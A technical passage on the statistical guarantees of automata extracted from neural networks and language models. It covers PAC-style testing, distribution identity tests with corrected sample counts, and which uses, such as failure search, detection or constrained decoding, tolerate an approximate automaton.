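If the automaton and the target disagree on more than a fraction α of all strings, the chance that they agree on all m test strings is at most (1 − α)^m, which is less than e^(−αm) = β/2^i. Over all proposals, these chances add up to at most β. So with confidence 1 − β ("probably"), an automaton that passes the test disagrees with the target on at most a fraction α of strings ("approximately").

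The share α applies only to strings drawn from the same distribution as the test strings. The automaton can be wrong about every string of a kind that is rare in that distribution, so the guarantee does not carry over to users who write different kinds of text. The guarantee also covers only decisions to accept or reject a string, not next-token probabilities.

A network trained on strings with two types of bracket illustrates the errors that the guarantee allows. With α and β both set to 0.005, one of five runs found strings that the network wrongly accepted. The other four finished within milliseconds, evidently without finding any. These results are consistent because a network can satisfy the guarantee while wrongly accepting fewer than 0.5% of strings drawn from the test distribution.

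When the search returns an empty automaton, the whole guarantee comes from the random test. For α = 0.0001 and β = 0.01, the cruise-control search tested about 66,800 strings and found no violations. Testing the network directly on the same number of random strings would have given the same guarantee without an automaton. Direct testing also works for a language model. If 30,000 sampled outputs contain no failure, the failure rate is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The automaton is more useful when there are violations, because it can show what they have in common.

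### Testing whether the distributions match

Agarwal and colleagues propose an identity test for whole distributions. It compares a known automaton with a source model that provides only samples of text. Here ε is a threshold for the ℓ1 distance between distributions over whole texts, which is twice the total variation distance. The test has five steps:

1. Find a length θ such that the automaton writes longer texts with probability below ε/3.
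2. Count the possible strings of up to θ tokens. Call this number k.
3. Draw a number of samples of the order of √k/ε² + k/log k, with the second term multiplied by a factor that depends on the required confidence.
4. Reject the automaton if more than ε/3 of the samples are longer than θ.
5. Otherwise, run an existing test for finite sets of outcomes on the remaining samples.

The test is supposed to accept whenever the distance is below ε and reject whenever it is above ε, but no test can do this with a fixed number of samples. Suppose there are only two possible texts and the automaton writes each half the time. With ε = 0.1, the test must accept a source that writes the first text with probability 0.5499 and reject one that writes it with probability 0.5501. Telling these apart takes on the order of 25 million samples, and halving the difference between the two probabilities quadruples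 that number. The difference can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of samples is always enough.

The test in step 5 avoids this problem by accepting distances below ε/3, rejecting distances above ε and allowing either answer in between. The proof sketch assumes that if the total distance is below ε, the distance on short strings must be below ε/3. This is wrong, because two distributions that produce only short strings can be 0.9ε apart.

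One can repair the guarantee by treating all strings longer than θ as a single outcome and running the test in step 5 on all k + 1 outcomes. This grouping reduces the distance by less than 2ε/3, so the repaired test accepts distances below ε/3 and rejects those above 5ε/3. With ε = 0.1, acceptance means the total variation distance is probably below 0.083, so no event's probability differs by more than 8.3 percentage points.

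The sample count is also too low. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the second term must be k/(ε² log k) when the two thresholds differ by a constant factor. The table gives rough numbers for ε = 0.1, leaving out constant factors.

| Vocabulary | Maximum length | k | Samples, original formula | Samples, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
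| 2 tokens | 10 | 2,047 | 4,800 | 31,000 |
| 50,000 tokens | 3 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁴ |

Texts from a language model are much longer than three tokens. The paper's formula for θ can hide this because it gives values far too small for automata that generate long texts. For a one-state automaton that continues with probability 0.99 after each token, the formula gives θ = 1, although 98% of its texts are longer than one token. The correct value is 338, which makes k about 10¹⁰² even with a vocabulary of two tokens.

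Far fewer samples are enough if the source model also reports the probability of each text. Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, prove that the number needed then depends only on the gap between the two thresholds, not on how many texts are possible. One can estimate δ by sampling texts x from the source and averaging max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)), whose expected value is exactly δ. About 18,000 texts give δ to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the vocabulary. Estimating it to within 0.0001 takes 10,000 times as many.

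### Which uses tolerate a loose automaton

An automaton can be useful without being accurate if someone checks its results on the source model.

| Use | Can the automaton be loose? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting how the model works | Yes | Experiments on the model can test each suggestion |
| Finding candidate failures | Yes | Running the model on a candidate shows whether the failure is real |
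| Flagging suspicious inputs | Often | A false alarm may cost only a second look |
| Guiding text generation | Often | The model still supplies the next-token probabilities |
| Estimating how often something happens | Only if δ is much smaller than the frequency | The estimate can be wrong by δ |
| Certifying that a rare failure is absent | No | The failure may be among the behaviour that the automaton lost |

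Dong and colleagues used their extracted automata to detect adversarial texts, which attackers alter to mislead a network. A detector can be useful even if it makes some mistakes. In guided generation, such as Sun and Meel's system, a hidden Markov model (HMM) that only loosely approximates the language model can distort the distribution of texts, even though every finished text meets the constraint.

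Searching for failures requires different settings than producing a compact summary. The cut-off for rare tokens that Weiss and colleagues used keeps the automaton small but removes the paths on which rare failures begin. Someone looking for failures should keep these paths and accept more false alarms, since a single run of the source model can check each one, whereas a search of the automaton cannot find a path that was removed.

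An automaton can guarantee that the combined system never writes a forbidden string if it controls the model's output instead of predicting it. It blocks every token that would lead to the string, so the guarantee holds however little the automaton resembles the model. This works only for failures that someone can specify as patterns of tokens, such as printing a phone number from a list. Dangerous advice can be worded in too many ways for a list to cover.
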